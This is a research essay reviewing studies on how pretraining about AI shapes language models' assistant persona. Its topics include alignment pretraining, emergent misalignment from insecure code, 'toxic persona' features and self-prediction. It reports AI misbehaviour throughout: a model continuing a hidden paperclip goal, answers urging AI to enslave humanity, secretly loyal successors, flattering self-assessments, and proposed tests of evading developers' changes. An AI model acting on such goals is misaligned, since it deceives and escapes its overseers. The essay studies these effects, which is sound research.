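Some of the evidence comes from a test in which researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it's hard to see how Claude's post-training would have rewarded an interest in them, so the model probably took the goal from what it had read about AI. This shows what the model expects a scheming AI to want, but not that the Assistant wanted paperclips before the researchers added that line.

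Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in language models' activations that separates assistant-like characters from other characters. Steering against this direction makes models respond as if they were not AI assistants. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions of those models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. Post-training therefore didn't have to create a concept of an assistant from nothing.

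### Four models with different reading about AI

If the Assistant's goals come from what a model has read about AI, changing the reading should change the goals. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by building four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. The intended difference was only in the text about AI:

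- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data.
- The misalignment model read ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems choose harmful actions.
- The alignment model read ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

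To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight question layouts.

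The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no documents for them.

| Model | Matched questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% | 21% |
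| Alignment | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives scores when the prompt describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Without that prompt, the alignment model scores 13% after post-training and the unfiltered model 35%.

The alignment model's low score on the textbook questions shows that it did more than memorise answers. But the same Claude model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the alignment model did not have to generalise very far. When the researchers instead added fiction with kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the scores improved much less.

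The unfiltered model's 45% is harder to interpret than the 9%. A model that always chose the first option would score 50%, because each question appeared with its options in both orders. The unfiltered model also favoured one answer position more than the other models did. Its score may therefore reflect a weak grasp of the questions as well as bad tendencies learned from the web.

Further models provide better evidence that training on text about bad AI does harm. These models received the invented documents only at the very end of pretraining. With 500 million tokens of misaligned examples, the score rose to 74% on the matched questions and 68% on the textbook questions, well above chance.

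### What later training leaves in place

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. The alignment model kept most of its advantage. Without a special prompt, the model with misaligned examples added at the end fell from 74% to 46%, still above the unfiltered model's 35%.

However, the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. This would make sense if post-training can suppress a behaviour more precisely when the model has learned a clear representation of it in pretraining. In that case, a character that is common in the pretraining text isn't necessarily the one the model ends up with.

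The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' scores stayed close to those they had after post-training, even though such harmless training could have undone the post-training and let older tendencies return.

The alignment model still became broadly misaligned, like the other models, after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Training on more text about good AI had changed its default answers but had not protected them against training in the opposite direction.

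The researchers trained each version only once and didn't use reinforcement learning in post-training. Their results show that pretraining can influence a model's later choices, but they didn't test whether that influence would survive prolonged reinforcement learning.

### Does a misalignment score measure a goal?

A model's choice between two lettered answers is weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour. The choice has no consequences, so the model never has to work around an obstacle.

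Before post-training, the score is closer to a measure of belief. Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave, and that the scores reflect propensities rather than capabilities. According to the persona selection model, the system acts by predicting what the Assistant would do. This claim needs testing, but if it is correct, the model's beliefs about AI assistants matter a great deal.

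A better test would let a model work on a computer for many steps and give it several ways to stop its developers from changing its settings. If the model tried one, found it blocked and looked for another, that would be some evidence that it was pursuing self-preservation. Tice and colleagues' models are too small for tasks like this.

### From insecure code to a villain

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which narrow training seems to select a character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.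 Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

The 20% rate applies to eight questions chosen for the purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The character table predicts this, since a good teacher would also supply insecure code for such a course.

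Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for internal features of GPT-4o that represent a persona. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from some of the model's pretraining text, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly.

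The most powerful feature, labeled "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Like the functional welfare axis, the feature seems to come from pretraining, and narrow training makes it more active.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers. The rewards gave the model no villainous text to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Turner expected reward to build on the robot's existing concept of diamonds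 in much the same way.

A single villain is too simple a description, though, because several of the ten features concern sarcasm, and different training data activated different combinations of features. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), training that made the model misaligned also weakened its features for refusal, empathy and its identity as an assistant. Training seems to shift many traits at once, including some that are part of the model's concept of itself. The shift is easy to reverse, at least in GPT-4o, where a few hundred good examples restored aligned answers.

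### Blocking the character during training

Steering shows that a feature can cause bad behaviour, but not that training has to use it. Nadaf tested whether it has to on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning.

To find these directions, Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was the same, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, and the resulting directions overlapped far more than random ones would. Most of this overlap lay outside the directions for writing style.

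Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step.

| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, with the persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

When Nadaf removed the directions after training had finished, misalignment fell by only about a third. The model may need these directions to become misaligned but have other ways to express misalignment afterwards, or removing them later may be a weaker intervention.

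With the directions removed, the model failed to learn even the bad advice it was training on, so the 0% result doesn't show that it learned the narrow task while avoiding the wider change. The random directions also made up less of the network's normal activity, so removing them was a gentler intervention.

Nadaf's attempt to repeat the comparison with the security course is harder to reconcile with the persona account. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. These rates are low, and the first training step did push the model further towards misalignment when the code lacked the educational framing. But in the finished models, the educational framing didn't reduce misaligned answers as expected.

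The experiments also do not show where the persona directions came from. Nadaf took them from a model that had already been through post-training, so some of them may have formed during post-training rather than pretraining.

### What models can say about their own behaviour

If a model's behaviour depends on a concept of itself, the model might be able to describe that behaviour. In 2025, Betley and others reported that fine-tuned models can describe behaviour that their training examples showed but never described, although nobody had trained them to report on themselves. For example, a model trained only on examples of choosing a risky gamble over a safe one might call itself a risk-taker.

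A model may describe its own behaviour correctly because one learned change produces both the behaviour and the description, which is a simpler explanation than self-observation. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small set of added weights is enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that a single steering vector can reproduce the effect. For example, one direction could make risky options more attractive and also make words such as "bold" more likely. The representations also differed from one kind of behaviour to another, which is evidence against a general self-concept that covers everything the model does.

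Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether ordinary models can predict their own tendencies. They used nine behavioural tests and 12 models, counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately. In one test, a model answered questions in many subjects, and the researchers recorded how often it gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict this rate in each subject for itself and, as a control, for capable AI agents in general.

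The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking models about themselves did not improve their predictions of their own behaviour. With the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering, with estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those it gave for a generic agent.

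In some of the tool-use tests, most of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour wasn't shared with other models, so predicting it well required information about that particular model. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved these predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before fine-tuning.

These results don't contradict the 2025 experiments, in which training gave a model one conspicuous trait, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for finer distinctions between situations. Their results suggest that a model's stated idea of itself is mostly an idea of AI assistants in general, which is roughly what pretraining would supply. This also complicates the persona selection model. If a model behaves differently from other assistants and can't describe the difference, either its persona has traits it can't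 report or something other than the persona is affecting its behaviour.

### Motives that no character had

Reward training strengthens any behavior that earns reward, whether or not a character in the pretraining text would have acted that way. Programs that started from random weights, with no characters to draw on, learned to play chess and Go very well. Critics of the persona account expect long reward training to similarly produce behavior in language models that doesn't come from any character. They note that this training can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which wouldn't happen if training only chose among human-like characters.

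Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen and describe a range of views. At one extreme is the view that the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. People in the field call this the masked shoggoth, after a fictional monster. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

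An intermediate possibility is that reward trains a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users talking, it could learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. None of the characters would be trying to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as if it were.

In one experiment, a preference affected what the model wrote outside the Assistant's turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a *user* flips a coin. Heads means that Claude will do a probability problem, which it likes, and tails means that it must plan to poison a city's water. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probabilities.

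Post-training must have caused the difference, but it could have done so in at least two ways. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may affect other text the model writes. The second explanation is compatible with the persona account, though it makes the account harder to refute.

Marks and colleagues' impression, which they haven't measured, is that the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, although developers greatly increased post-training that year. They expect that still more post-training could create goals that belong to no persona. Wang and colleagues' reward experiments support the persona account, but they rewarded bad advice, which many fictional characters give. They provide less evidence about what happens after long training on tasks unlike anything in the pretraining text.

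Researchers could test this with the models that Tice and colleagues have released. They could give the unfiltered and alignment models increasing amounts of the same reward training, on tasks that favour neither good nor bad behaviour. If the difference in misalignment between them shrank steadily, reward would be replacing what the models had learned from reading about AI. If it stayed the same, the pretrained concept would still be affecting what they do.

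### Does the self-concept cause the behaviour?

What a model says about itself predicts its behaviour poorly, so it probably isn't the main cause of that behaviour. The model's internal representation of who is speaking is a more likely cause, since Nadaf changed behaviour by editing such representations, as did Wang and colleagues. But an internal direction that makes a speaker reckless could affect any character the model writes. To show that a *self*-concept matters, researchers have to change what the model believes about a certain kind of character, and then change only whether the model takes itself to be that character.

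Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and others that comes close to showing that a model's idea of what it is shapes what it pursues. The researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Once the model took on that identity, it followed a fact about the character as a rule for its own behaviour. However, answering in German is a habit rather than a goal, since the model didn't have to overcome any obstacle to do it.

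Tice and colleagues tried something similar with values. They trained a model on stories in which an entity with an invented name behaves admirably, then told the model it was that entity. The model's misalignment score was lower than that of a model trained on unfiltered text. But they had also removed discussion of AI from its training text, which lowers the score on its own, so the improvement may have had little to do with the name.

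The two designs could be combined. Researchers could train a model on documents which say that Pangolin always tries to save electricity, then give it long computer tasks in which it can save electricity in several ways. They would run each task twice, telling the model that it is Pangolin in one run and a different assistant in the other, and would sometimes block the easiest way to save electricity. If the model looked for another way only when it was told it was Pangolin, its goal would depend on its concept of itself. If it did so under both names, the documents would have taught it to value saving electricity whichever assistant it thought it was.
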